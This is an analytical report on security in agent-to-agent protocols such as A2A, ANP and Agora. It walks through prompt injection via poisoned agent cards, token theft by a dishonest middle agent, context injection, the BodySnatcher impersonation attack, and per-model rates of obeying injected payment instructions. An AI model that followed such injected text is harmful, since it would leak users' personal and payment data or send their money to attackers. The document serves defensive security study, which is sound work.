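| Submitted | The airline's server has accepted the request | Work begins |
| Working | The agent is searching fares | The task finishes or pauses |
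| Input required | The agent needs the name in the passenger's passport | The client replies |
| Authorization required | The agent needs access to the customer's loyalty points | Someone grants or refuses access |
| Completed | The agent has booked the seat | Nothing; the task is closed |
| Failed | The airline's payment system was down | Nothing; the task is closed |
| Canceled | The customer changed their mind in time | Nothing; the task is closed |
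| Rejected | The airline doesn't fly to Oslo | Nothing; the task is closed |

A closed task accepts no more messages, so any further request needs a new task.

The client can check an open task's state at intervals or keep a connection open for live updates. For long tasks, it can register a web address where the airline's agent sends notifications. The airline's server then sends requests to an address that someone else chose, which creates the same risk of server-side request forgery as in the flawed MCP servers. Ghumare notes that the agent should refuse to call addresses inside private networks. The airline's agent MUST attach the credentials that the client supplied for these notifications, and the client MUST check that each notification refers to a task it expects. The client SHOULD also verify that the notification came from the airline, but this is not required.

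Other partners may have tasks on the same server. When a client asks for a list of tasks, the server MUST return only those the client is allowed to see. The server SHOULD also give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist as for one that belongs to somebody else. Otherwise, as Ghumare explains, a caller could try identifiers and learn which ones are in use.

The airline's agent pauses the task to ask for the name on the customer's passport, and the client sends it in a new message with the same task identifier. The specification does not limit what a remote agent may ask for during such a pause, so the client's developer has to decide which details the client can share without asking the customer.

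An agent can also pause a task to get authorization. Suppose the customer wants to pay with loyalty points held by a bank, and the airline's agent needs a token from the bank to spend them. The agent changes the task's state and MUST explain what it needs, unless the two companies have already settled this. It MUST also arrange to receive the token outside the A2A conversation, unless they have agreed on another way. For example, the customer could log in on the bank's own page, and the bank could send the token straight to the airline's agent. An agent can use the same state to ask for a person's approval before it does something destructive.

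The travel company's agent can't grant access to the points itself. If it is working on a task for another agent, such as the customer's personal assistant, it can put that task into the same state and pass the request on. A request for permission can travel up a whole delegation chain this way. If the token came back down the chain inside A2A messages, every agent along the way could read it. For companies that send credentials in these messages anyway, the specification recommends tying each credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypting it so that only that agent can read it.

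Ghumare, who read the specification in August 2026, reports that an agent also must not treat the authorization state itself as permission for anything, or assume that a credential granted in one pause covers later messages on the same task. The airline's agent MAY continue as soon as it has the token, without waiting for the client. It could spend the points before the travel company's agent learns that the customer has logged in, so the client SHOULD keep following the task during the pause.

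### The context identifier and the returned artifacts

After the booking, the customer may make another request, such as adding a suitcase. The travel company's agent opens a new task and includes the context identifier from the first one, so that the airline's agent can match the request to the right flight. A context identifier groups the tasks and messages in one conversation. The airline's agent MAY create one when it receives the first message, and if it does, it MUST return it to the travel company's agent. It MAY also accept one that the travel company's agent proposes. It MUST reject a message that pairs a task from one context with the identifier of another.

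The airline decides what to store under the identifier. Its agent MAY keep the conversation and give it to the language model again during the second task, and MAY delete it after a time. The airline SHOULD document any deletion policy. If the agent keeps the history, the customer doesn't have to repeat details, but the passport name stays in the system longer. If someone planted an instruction in the first task, the model may read it again in the second.

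After booking the seat, the airline's agent returns an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. This one could have two parts, a booking record as structured data and a PDF ticket. Every artifact MUST have an identifier and at least one part. Agents SHOULD deliver results as artifacts and use messages only to communicate about the task.

This separation could matter in a dispute. Suppose the airline's agent says in a message that the ticket is refundable for 24 hours, and the airline later refuses the refund. The airline's agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the travel company's agent may never receive some of them if it loses its connection. Under the specification, clients must not rely on messages for critical information unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The travel company's agent should therefore ask for the refund terms in the artifact and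 keep its own copy. But an artifact has no standard field for a signature, so it would not prove on its own to a court or a card company that the airline's agent issued it.

### What opaque execution protects and what it hides

The travel company's agent never saw how the airline's agent worked during this exchange. This opaque execution keeps the airline's trade secrets private and lets the airline rebuild its agent on another model, or replace it with ordinary software, without asking partners to change theirs. It also has a security benefit. A client agent misled by a hostile email can ask the airline's agent for a booking, but A2A gives it no direct access to the airline's seat database.

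The travel company cannot use A2A to find out whether the airline's agent sent the passport details to a subcontractor's agent, or whether it compared every fare before calling one the cheapest. A "completed" task state doesn't confirm either, because the airline's agent reports that state itself.

How serious this is depends on whether the client can check the result some other way. The travel company can look up the booking reference in the airline's reservation system to see whether the seat exists. To check the claim about the cheapest fare, it would have to repeat the search through another channel, which removes much of the benefit of hiring the agent. It has no technical way to check what happened to the passport details, and would need a contract that allows audits.

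Agents can provide more information through extensions, which add agreed fields to A2A. In one of the specification's examples, a research agent returns a summary with the title, address and supporting passage of each source. The client can then open each source independently of the agent and compare it with the summary. An airline's fare calculation would rarely be available for the client to check in this way.

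Each company can at least keep a good record of what its own agent does. Ghumare recommends labeling log entries with the task and context identifiers, which both companies know. If a booking goes wrong, their investigators could match the two logs at the point where one agent passed the task to the other. They would still need the airline's cooperation to see which tools its agent had used.

### How Agent Network Protocol and Agora differ

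A2A relies on logins that the remote agent's owner accepts and on message formats fixed in advance. Two other open protocols make different choices. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares these two with A2A and MCP. The researchers work at the University of New Brunswick's cybersecurity institute and at Mastercard.

Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralized identifier, a name linked to cryptographic keys that the agent's owner controls. The owner can use the keys to prove that the name is theirs without an account from a common issuer. The travel company's agent could then identify itself to an airline it had never dealt with, although the airline would still have to decide whether to sell to it. ANP also lets two agents negotiate which protocol to use for the rest of their exchange.

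Agora takes negotiation further by letting agents agree in ordinary language on how to exchange information and record the agreement in a Protocol Document. Other agents can reuse the document, even if they have never been in contact. The airline's and travel company's agents could work out a booking format once and follow it afterwards with less computation. This is more flexible than A2A, but a forged or outdated document can spread faulty instructions to every agent that reuses it.

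Anbiaee and colleagues assess twelve weaknesses across three stages: setting an agent up, running it and updating it. For each weakness they rate likelihood (L) and impact (I) as low, medium or high, scored from 1 to 3, and multiply them to get the risk:

R = L × I

A score of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A weakness with medium likelihood and high impact scores 2 × 3 = 6, so its risk is high. Their overall findings are as follows:

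| Protocol | Setting up | Running | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Between ANP and the two riskier protocols, MCP and Agora | Moderate | Login tokens limit the damage, but old versions remain a problem |
| ANP | Low to medium | Mixed: strong identity, but faults can spread between its layers | Lower than the others, with some disruption likely |
| Agora | High, because agents declare their own identities | High | High |

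These ratings are expert judgments based on specifications and design documents, because the protocols were too new to have much of a record of real incidents. The researchers found no earlier published security analysis of ANP or Agora. The ranking is therefore a reasoned prediction about the designs and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

Anbiaee and colleagues describe A2A's cards as unsigned, but the protocol has had a signature field since version 0.3, released in July 2025. Their broader point still holds, because signing is optional and protection depends on each deployment. A bigger problem is that their moderate ratings for A2A repeatedly assume OAuth tokens with limited permissions. OAuth is only one of the five login types, and a card need not declare any. An A2A agent that uses a single shared API key would deserve a worse rating.

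Their case for ANP is also uneven. They credit its identifiers with preventing impersonation, but warn elsewhere that malicious ANP agents could imitate reputable ones or exaggerate their abilities to attract work. Both claims can be true, because an identifier proves that the same owner controls the same keys, but a stranger can still create a valid one and claim to be an airline.

In the paper's one experiment, which tested MCP, the researchers connected a client to a legitimate server and a malicious one that offered a payment tool with the same name, and counted how often the client called the malicious server's tool. When the client took the first match, it chose the malicious server in all 100 trials if that server came first in the list, and in none if it came second. When the two descriptions were identical and the client broke ties at random, it chose the malicious server in 52 of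 100 trials. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they confirm that a tool's name does not identify its provider but do not estimate how often real clients call the wrong tool. Anbiaee and colleagues note that the test would need to be redesigned for A2A, ANP or Agora.

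## How the caller's identity is lost between agents

A2A authenticates one connection at a time. According to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide in the protocol's documentation, the two sides establish identity in the web connection that carries a message, not in the message itself. That connection ends at the next agent. If the airline's agent uses another agent to help with the travel company's booking, it logs in there as itself, and the second agent receives no information about the travel company.

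### What each party knows in a chain of three companies

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent, A, to book a flight and pay for it with loyalty points. A passes the request to a booking service's agent, B, which passes it to the airline's agent, C. To spend the points, C needs a token from the bank that holds them. Every company follows A2A's rules and checks the login of whoever calls it.

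| Party | Whose identity it has checked | What A2A does not tell it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The travel company's | That B and C are involved, and which of them wants the points |
| A, the travel company's agent | The customer's and B's | That B hired C |
| B, the booking service's agent | A's and C's | Who the customer is |
| C, the airline's agent | B's | Who the customer is, and that the work began with A |
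| The bank | The customer's, at login | Which agents passed the request along, and for what task |

The logins show that the customer called A, that A called B and that B called C, but not that B called C on this customer's behalf. B's request to C would look the same if B were acting for another client or for itself. C can therefore decide only what B may do in general. If B needs access to many customers' bookings to do its job, C can't limit B to the bookings of the customer who is asking now.

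Losing the caller's identity also causes problems when neither agent is malicious. At Eon, the definition of "active customer" can depend on the team and region of the person asking. Schifter explains that unless the data agent receives that person's identity, it answers as a general service account. Eon found no proper place in A2A for this information, so it writes the user and session into the context identifier. The data agent reads them from there and consults the data catalog with that user's token. The method works because Eon owns both agents and can make them interpret the identifier the same way.

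T-Systems, a German IT company, uses message metadata for the same purpose on its agent platform. When a caller logs in with a key or token, the platform identifies the user from that login. When one agent passes work to another, the metadata can also include the user, their role and the agents that have already handled the task. This helps honest companies trace a request, but B could leave itself out or name a different customer, and C could not tell unless a party it trusts had signed the entries.

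### How a dishonest agent in the middle collects credentials

Lotfi and colleagues describe what an attacker could do by running B. In the loyalty-points example, the attack would go as follows:

1. The customer logs in to A and asks for the booking.
2. A passes the task to B under A's own login, so the customer's identity stops at A.
3. B passes the task to C, which pauses it to ask for access to the points.
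4. C's request travels back through B to A. It does not identify the customer, the chain or the agent that made it.
5. A shows the request to the customer, who sees it as coming from A. A2A gives the customer no way to check who wants the points or whether the request is genuine.
6. The customer logs in at the bank and obtains a token. If the token goes back down the chain in A2A messages, B can copy it before passing it on, and use it again later.

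B could repeat this with every customer that A sends and never have to send a forbidden message. It would not need C, because A cannot distinguish a request that B relays from one that B made up.

Whether B can steal the token depends on how it travels. If the bank sends it straight to the airline, outside the A2A conversation, B never holds it. But B passes on the request that starts this process, so it could replace the airline's details with its own. To catch this, the customer would have to notice the wrong name on the bank's page.

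Some products send tokens through A2A messages. One MuleSoft security policy accepts an additional access token in the message body and, if the token is missing, returns a response saying that the task needs more authorization. This is safe enough between two companies that trust each other with the token, but not in a longer chain.

The specification advises encrypting such a credential for the agent that asked for it. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this is impossible in a chain, because the protocol never identifies the agent that made the original request. A receives the request from B, so A would encrypt the token for B.

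How much B gains also depends on what the token permits and for how long. A thief can do far less with a token for a single payment that expires in five minutes than with one that opens the whole loyalty account. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification explicitly leaves open what such a permission covers, how long it lasts and how someone revokes it. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, but Lotfi and colleagues independently list a similar problem among their findings.

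The customer's identity is therefore lost in every chain that uses only A2A's standard fields. Whether credentials are also at risk depends on decisions by the companies and the bank.

### A2ABreak and attacks that break no rule

Lotfi and colleagues at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas examined version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification for attacks of this kind. They assumed that the attacker has a valid login, sends only messages that A2A allows, and may act as a client, a remote agent or an agent in between. They also assumed that everyone follows every recommendation and turns on every optional protection, such as signed Agent Cards. An attack that works under these conditions does not need a programming error, so every product that follows the specification could be vulnerable to it.

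The researchers' tool, A2ABreak, uses two of Anthropic's language models, and people check the output between stages. It first turns the specification's prose into 929 short formal statements. One pass extracts definitions, such as the list of task states, and another extracts the rules marked MUST, SHOULD or MAY. A further step compares each statement with the original text to catch anything the model made up.

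The tool then builds a finite-state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. For example, a task moves from "working" to "authorization required" when the agent needs a credential. Only 283 of the 929 statements described states or transitions. Removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions.

Finally, a language model searches the map for missing checks. A vulnerability, as the researchers define it, has three parts:

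V = (π, ρ, φ)

Here π is a path through the map that a rule-abiding attacker can take, ρ is a security goal in the specification that the path violates, and φ is the missing rule that would prevent the violation. For identity loss, the path is the chain from the customer to C and back, and the missing rule would require each agent to pass on who started the task.

The tool found eleven vulnerabilities that the researchers accepted:

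| Stage of the exchange | Finding | What can go wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills it does not have | Leaked and false data |
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A valid signature may come from an impostor's key | Leaked data |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client enters another client's conversation | Leaked and altered data |
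| Task execution | Leak after revocation | A live update stream continues after a client loses its access | Leaked data |
| Task execution | Gap in checks on partial results | Pieces of a result can change or go missing unnoticed | Altered data |
| Task execution | Simultaneous access | A task changes between the permission check and the action | Leaked and altered data |
| Task execution | Unverified notification address | The agent sends updates to an address the client may not control | Leaked data, outage |
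| Interruption | Growing authorization | A pause for authorization yields wider rights than intended | Leaked and altered data |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Nobody further down the chain can verify who began the task | Leaked data |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents that have hired one another in a circle all wait | Outage |
| Interruption | No time limit on pauses | A paused task stays open indefinitely | Outage |

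The paper explains only three of these in detail: skill claims, context injection and identity loss. It lists the other eight by name, stage, type of harm and passage in the specification, so readers have less to judge them by.

The researchers also checked those three with formal models written in Alloy and TLA+, languages that describe a system precisely enough for software to search for cases where a rule fails. The software found such a case in each model, even with A2A's existing protections included. When the researchers added their proposed fix, the rule held. This is good evidence that the reasoning is sound, provided the models match the specification. It doesn't show that any deployed agent is vulnerable, because the researchers didn't attack one and left reproducing the findings on running agents to future work.

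### How reliable the eleven findings are

A2ABreak produced 17 candidates in five runs, and its own verification step rejected one. The paper's first three authors then reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, discarded one as a duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. The tool's precision, the share of its reported findings that were correct, was therefore:

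precision = 11 / (11 + 4) = 73.3%

The reviewers had also built the tool, so this figure measures its agreement with its makers. An outside expert might have accepted fewer findings, particularly if they thought the specification deliberately left a decision to developers. The researchers do not count a vague remark that developers may decide as a deliberate choice.

They also report an F1 score of 84.6%. This score combines precision with recall, the share of all real vulnerabilities that a tool finds:

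F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 73.3%, an F1 score of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's vulnerabilities, so recall can be perfect only among the candidates the tool itself produced. The score therefore doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool failed to list.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models A2ABreak uses, only the specification and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because they broke rules the model had missed. This suggests that the map helps, but two runs with one prompt are a weak test of what the model could do alone.

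The researchers also tested A2ABreak's map-building stages on 14 other protocols for which experts had already drawn state machines. Under the more generous of their scoring methods, in which a language model matched differently worded labels, A2ABreak recovered 104 of the experts' 108 states and 210 of their 297 transitions. It produced 804 transitions in total, and the researchers attribute the extra ones to behavior that the specifications define but the experts' simpler diagrams omit. Because A2ABreak missed some of the experts' transitions, its map of A2A may also lack some, and an attack that uses one of those would not appear among the eleven.

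A full run costs about $41 in model fees, and checking each finding takes a person about 15 minutes or less, so the A2A project could repeat the analysis for every new version of the specification.

### Cross-client context injection

The A2A Protocol specification requires servers to check access when a client performs an operation on a task, so that clients can't see tasks they aren't authorized to access. It requires no such check for a context, which groups the tasks in one conversation, and it doesn't give a context an owner.

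Suppose the airline also accepts bookings from a rival travel agency. The conversation between the travel company's agent and the airline's agent includes a passenger's passport name and the most the customer will pay. The rival logs in with its own valid account and sends a message with the travel company's context identifier but no task identifier, which is how a client normally starts a new task in an existing conversation. The server checks that any task in a message belongs to the stated context. This message has none, so it passes, and the server creates a new task inside the travel company's conversation.

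If the airline's agent gives its language model the stored history, the rival can ask for a summary of what the customer wants and receive the passport name and the price limit. It can also plant false information, for example that the customer has agreed to a more expensive fare. The model may read this when the travel company sends its next request and choose the wrong ticket. The access checks on the travel company's own tasks would not raise an alarm, because those tasks remain protected.

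The attacker needs an account with the same remote agent and a valid context identifier, and the agent must store history under that identifier without checking who is asking. If the agent serves the public, many companies could get an account. Agents don't have to store history, but some software makes it easy to do so without checking the caller. According to its *A2A Protocol Compliance*, the fast-agent framework can use the context identifier to choose which running copy of an agent receives a message. A developer who uses this setting for several clients would need to check separately that each client owns the identifier it sends.

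An attacker is very unlikely to guess a well-made identifier. The sample in MuleSoft's documentation has the format of a version 4 UUID, a standard random identifier with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. If a server had a million open conversations, an attacker making a million guesses a second would need on average more than 10¹⁷ years to guess the identifier of any one of them.

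Identifiers are easier to guess if a company builds them from meaningful parts. Eon's contain the application, the user and the session, so someone who knew the format and a user's name would only have to guess the session. Eon controls both agents, which limits who can try. The same design would be dangerous on a server open to other companies, especially if the server took the user's identity from the identifier without checking it against the login.

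An attacker would most likely learn a context identifier by finding it written down somewhere. If developers log these identifiers, as Ghumare recommends, any employee, monitoring supplier or intruder who can read the logs will have them too. In March 2026, *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, by a researcher with the GitHub username amit-raut, listed logs among the possible sources, along with server-side request forgery, which an attacker might use to extract identifiers from an internal service. Listing tasks by context should not reveal identifiers because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server returns only tasks the caller is allowed to see.

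Context injection is therefore a realistic threat from someone who already has partial access, but much less so from a stranger. Relying on the identifier's secrecy would still be a mistake, because companies do not usually protect it like a password.

### What developers can fix without a new specification

amit-raut reported the problem as a flaw in A2A's official Python toolkit and proposed a fix. The server would record the first caller to use each context and refuse anyone else. By default, however, it would only log a warning, so that existing products kept working. Google's automated code reviewer noticed that the proposed code kept the owners' names only in memory. After a restart, an attacker could become the owner of an old conversation by being the first to use its identifier.

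The maintainers disagreed that the toolkit should enforce one policy. One replied that A2A does not restrict a context to a single user and that the agent's developer decides who may use it. Another explained that the toolkit passes the context identifier to the developer's code but never uses it to store or fetch data. The developer's code also receives the authenticated caller's details, so it can keep each caller's history separate.

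This is a reasonable defense of the toolkit, since colleagues may want to share a conversation, but it is less convincing for the specification. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a context should belong to the client that created it, and that the server must refuse everyone else unless the owner has authorized them, which would still allow sharing. The project's own sample code also shows why a default matters. In April, one maintainer corrected what he called "a few bad patterns" in it, which other developers may already have copied.

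A developer who runs a server can close several of the other gaps alone by setting a time limit on paused tasks, ending a live stream when a client loses its access, and confirming that a client controls the address it gives for notifications. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) reports that version 1.1.0 of A2A's Java toolkit improves the protection of tasks by letting a server decide access for each user, which is useful when one service has many customers.

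However, these checks can only distinguish between callers that the server can identify. If the airline sees all of the travel company's requests as coming from the company itself, it can tell them apart from a rival's requests, but it can't tell two of the company's customers apart unless the company's agent identifies them. Without that information, a mistake in the agent could put one customer's request into another customer's conversation, and the airline's ownership check would allow it.

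No single developer can fix identity loss across a whole chain. A could attach a signed statement about the customer, but B might remove it and C might not be able to read it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want the specification to define a signed record of the delegation chain and tokens that only the intended agent can use. Until then, A can protect its customers by never forwarding credentials through B and by refusing any authorization request that does not state which agent would get access and why.

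No later version of the specification appears to have fixed either problem. The A2A steering committee has responded to the two findings Lotfi and colleagues reported, context injection and identity loss, but discussions continue. In late August 2026, AGNTCY still described the limits of a permission as undefined, and Schifter was still requesting a standard place to state who is asking. The September program of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), a conference on agent protocols, includes a talk by two A2A maintainers on version 1.0. The listed improvements include signed cards, support for several customers on one server and newer OAuth logins, but no way to carry the original caller's identity. Version 1.1 of the specification, which is separate from version 1.1.0 of the Java toolkit, is still a release candidate.

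### BodySnatcher and an identity based on an email address

A server can also accept an identity without verifying it. In January 2026, AppOmni published an attack on ServiceNow in which an outsider with no account could act as any user whose email address they knew. Aaron Costello, who also found the Now Assist attack, named it BodySnatcher.

The attack came through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Companies can connect it to services such as Slack so employees can order a laptop or report a fault without opening ServiceNow. Each connection has a record, called a provider, which determines how ServiceNow checks incoming messages and matches the sender to an account. ServiceNow added providers so outside agents could communicate with its own over A2A.

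These providers used the same fixed secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where the providers were active. They also matched senders to accounts by email address alone, without a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The secret was meant to show that a message came from a trusted service, and ServiceNow then accepted whatever email address the message contained.

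On their own, these weaknesses let an attacker do little more than message the help desk in someone else's name. The attacker could not see the reply, which ServiceNow sent to a preset address. The attack became serious when Costello found a way to start AI agents through the same interface.

ServiceNow's interface for A2A did require a login. But it converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. Costello worked out the format and sent a request of the same kind directly to the Virtual Agent interface, which had no equivalent login requirement. There he could run any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to use, even if the company had never made that agent available in a chat. His demonstration ran as follows:

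1. He sent a message with the shared secret, an administrator's email address and the identifier of a ready-made agent for managing records. That identifier was the same at every customer.
2. The message told the agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role.
3. The agent asked for confirmation before creating the user. Costello could not see the question, so he waited eight to ten seconds and sent "Please proceed".
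4. The agent created the user and asked for confirmation again before assigning the role. He sent the same reply.
5. He set a password for the new account through the normal "forgot password" page and logged in as an administrator.

The confirmation step failed because ServiceNow sent the confirmation request to the wrong place and accepted the attacker's answer. Requiring a person's approval would have stopped Costello's ticket-copying attack, because a real administrator was present to refuse, but it offers no protection when the attacker can answer as that administrator.

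ServiceNow received the report on 23 October 2025 and had fixed the flaw by 30 October. It replaced the shared credentials and removed the record-management agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, includes ServiceNow's own description and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the record, ServiceNow updated its hosted instances in October and supplied updates to self-hosted customers, partners and hosted customers with unusual configurations. The advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* refers only to "the majority of hosted instances".

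Customers who run ServiceNow themselves have to install the fix. They need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni lists 5.0.24 as the earliest affected version of Now Assist AI Agents and ServiceNow lists 5.0.26, but they agree on the fixed versions.

There is no sign that criminals used the flaw. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as saying it was unaware of any exploitation against its customers. In January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to MITRE's record of the flaw, which also lists no exploitation. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow agents and offers no comparison with other flaws. ServiceNow's severity score and the speed of its fix support the view that the flaw was critical.

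BodySnatcher was a mistake in one company's product, not a result of A2A's rules. A stricter specification might not have prevented it, because the attack bypassed the A2A interface. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a service links an outside sender to an account, which would have stopped Costello at the impersonation stage. In ServiceNow, this requires both changing the setting and having the script that links the accounts carry out the check. AppOmni also advises companies to switch off unused agents, because an outsider could reach an active agent even if no employee could find it in a chat.

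## How agents are listed, chosen and paid in an open marketplace

An attacker in an open marketplace can list an agent under their own name, wait for clients to hire it and collect the payment, whereas the outsider in BodySnatcher had to impersonate an employee. Suppose a traveler asks a personal assistant to book a hotel in Oslo, where the assistant has no agreement with any seller. The assistant has to find an agent, read its description, compare offers and pay, and at each stage it relies on text that a stranger wrote.

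### Finding an agent and believing its card

A client can find a remote agent in four ways, which differ in who has checked the agent beforehand.

| Way of finding the agent | Who selected it | Where deception can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Known address | The client's owner, who typed it in | The agent's owner changes the card or the agent later |
| Partner list | The client's company, usually after signing a contract | An honest partner's agent passes on a stranger's text |
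| Registry | The registry's operator, which may or may not check entries | False entries, or false answers from an impostor registry |
| Open search | The client's own model, from whatever matches the query | Anything a seller publishes |

A registry is one more party the client has to trust, because a false answer from it can send the client to the wrong server. The preprint *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports this weakness in two open platforms. One is uAgents, a toolkit from Fetch.ai, whose agents look up one another's current addresses in a central directory, the Almanac. The toolkit accepts the address it receives without checking a signature or whether the address belongs to the right agent. When Louck pointed the real software at a fake directory, the software sent a message containing a made-up payment credential to his server. The other platform,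 CoralOS, downloads agent descriptions from its marketplace without verifying them.

Louck configured his own copy of uAgents to use the fake directory. An attacker targeting someone else's copy would first have to divert traffic meant for the Almanac, for example by tampering with the system that translates domain names into addresses. Directories could prevent the attack by signing their answers, if clients checked the signatures.

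A signature shows who published an entry, but not whether the entry is true. An owner can sign a card claiming that its agent "books rooms at 40 Oslo hotels" even if it doesn't. An operator could test each agent before listing it, but an agent that runs on its owner's server can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

Two open collections for agents had security failures in 2026, though neither is a marketplace of the kind described here. One is ClawHub, a public catalog of add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves. Attackers placed malicious add-ons in the catalog. ClawHub calls its add-ons skills, but unlike the skills listed on an Agent Card, they are instructions and code that the user's agent loads. As in an agent marketplace, strangers publish the entries and users rely on the descriptions. But a malicious add-on has the permissions of the user's agent,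 while a hired agent runs on its owner's server and receives only what the client sends.

The operator of Moltbook, a forum where agents post messages, left its database exposed. This was an ordinary website security failure that didn't require one agent to deceive another. The case offers little evidence about how agents choose whom to trust, because they don't hire or pay one another by posting on a forum. It is relevant to marketplace operators because they also keep account data for many owners' agents in one place.

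### How a description becomes an instruction

A client's model has to read a card before it can decide whether to hire the agent, and reading it can be enough for an attack. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, demonstrates this with a simulated hotel booking. Keysight, which sells tools for testing network security, built a client agent that could fetch web pages, send data to any web address, delegate tasks, list its tools and run Python code. It also built a hotel-booking agent and put malicious instructions in the description on that agent's card. The attack ran as follows:

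1. The client agent downloaded and stored the cards of all the remote agents it knew, before any user had asked for anything.
2. A user asked for a hotel and supplied a name, a city, dates and payment card details.
3. The client's software combined its standing instructions, the user's request, every stored card and the list of tools into one prompt. It asked the model which agent should do the work and what steps to take.
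4. The model planned to send the whole booking to a web address from the poisoned description, and then to delegate the task to the hotel agent.
5. The software carried out both steps. The attacker received the user's personal and payment details, and the booking went ahead.

The description became an instruction in the third step, when the software put a stranger's text next to its own instructions without marking which was which. The prompt included every stored card, so a poisoned card might also affect bookings that go to a different agent.

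Keysight doesn't name the model or report the number of trials or the success rate, so its test shows that the attack can work but not how often. Keysight also designed the client, including the tool that could send data anywhere. A client limited to the addresses of approved agents would not have made the extra request. The client's developer could also have kept the card number out of the planning prompt, since the model doesn't need it to choose a hotel agent. Keysight also has a commercial interest in the attack, because it sells a simulated version in its testing product, CyPerf.

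Louck measured how often models obey instructions of this kind. He wrote three versions of a description of a payment agent for CoralOS's marketplace, each with an instruction to send payments to an attacker's digital wallet. One presented the instruction as a compliance rule, another as a technical override and the third as an order from an authority. He gave them to eight models, with 180 trials per model. He counted an attack as successful only when the model chose the attacker's wallet for the payment, so quoting the address while refusing did not count.

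| Model | Share of trials in which it chose the attacker's wallet |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, resisted every time, while the larger GPT-4o usually obeyed. Louck concludes that a model's safety training matters more than its size. That is plausible, but he didn't compare the same model with and without it. Each trial was a single call to a model, not a complete purchase, and most of the models were no longer current when he published the results in July 2026.

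### Choosing among offers in Magentic Marketplace

A seller can also influence an agent by ordinary commercial means, such as a fake award or a quick reply. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where assistant agents represent customers and service agents represent businesses. The agents can search the market, exchange messages, make offers and pay.

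All the customers and businesses were artificial. Customers wanted particular Mexican dishes, or services from building contractors, together with features such as live music or outdoor seating. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

U = V × F − P

Here V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. V is set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, V is $20, so a customer who pays $9 for the right meal gains $20 − $9 = $11, while a customer who pays $9 for a meal that is missing something they asked for loses $9.

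When the market gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed how one business described itself. They tried invented awards, false claims of popularity, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried two prompt injections, one that ordered agents to pick the business and a stronger one that announced an emergency at its competitors. They then measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that the dishonest business received.

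These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although with Gemini the dishonest restaurant received an average of 1.6 payments under the stronger injection. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B), prompt injection often directed every payment to the dishonest business. The two open models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented reviews.

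The order of search results and the order in which offers arrived had different effects. In the search test, three identical businesses rotated through the three positions in the results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the last position most often, in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

Every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but the actual range was wider. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5.

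This tendency could help a dishonest seller even when the client's model resists prompt injection, because the seller only has to make the first offer that looks acceptable. A marketplace operator could remove the advantage of responding quickly by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. Models might then favor the first offer in the list, so the operator would also have to vary the order.

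The simulation left out some protections found in real markets. Agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so a business that cheated one customer did not lose later ones as a result. The findings therefore describe first encounters between strangers better than repeated trade.

### Newer models and false claims about stock

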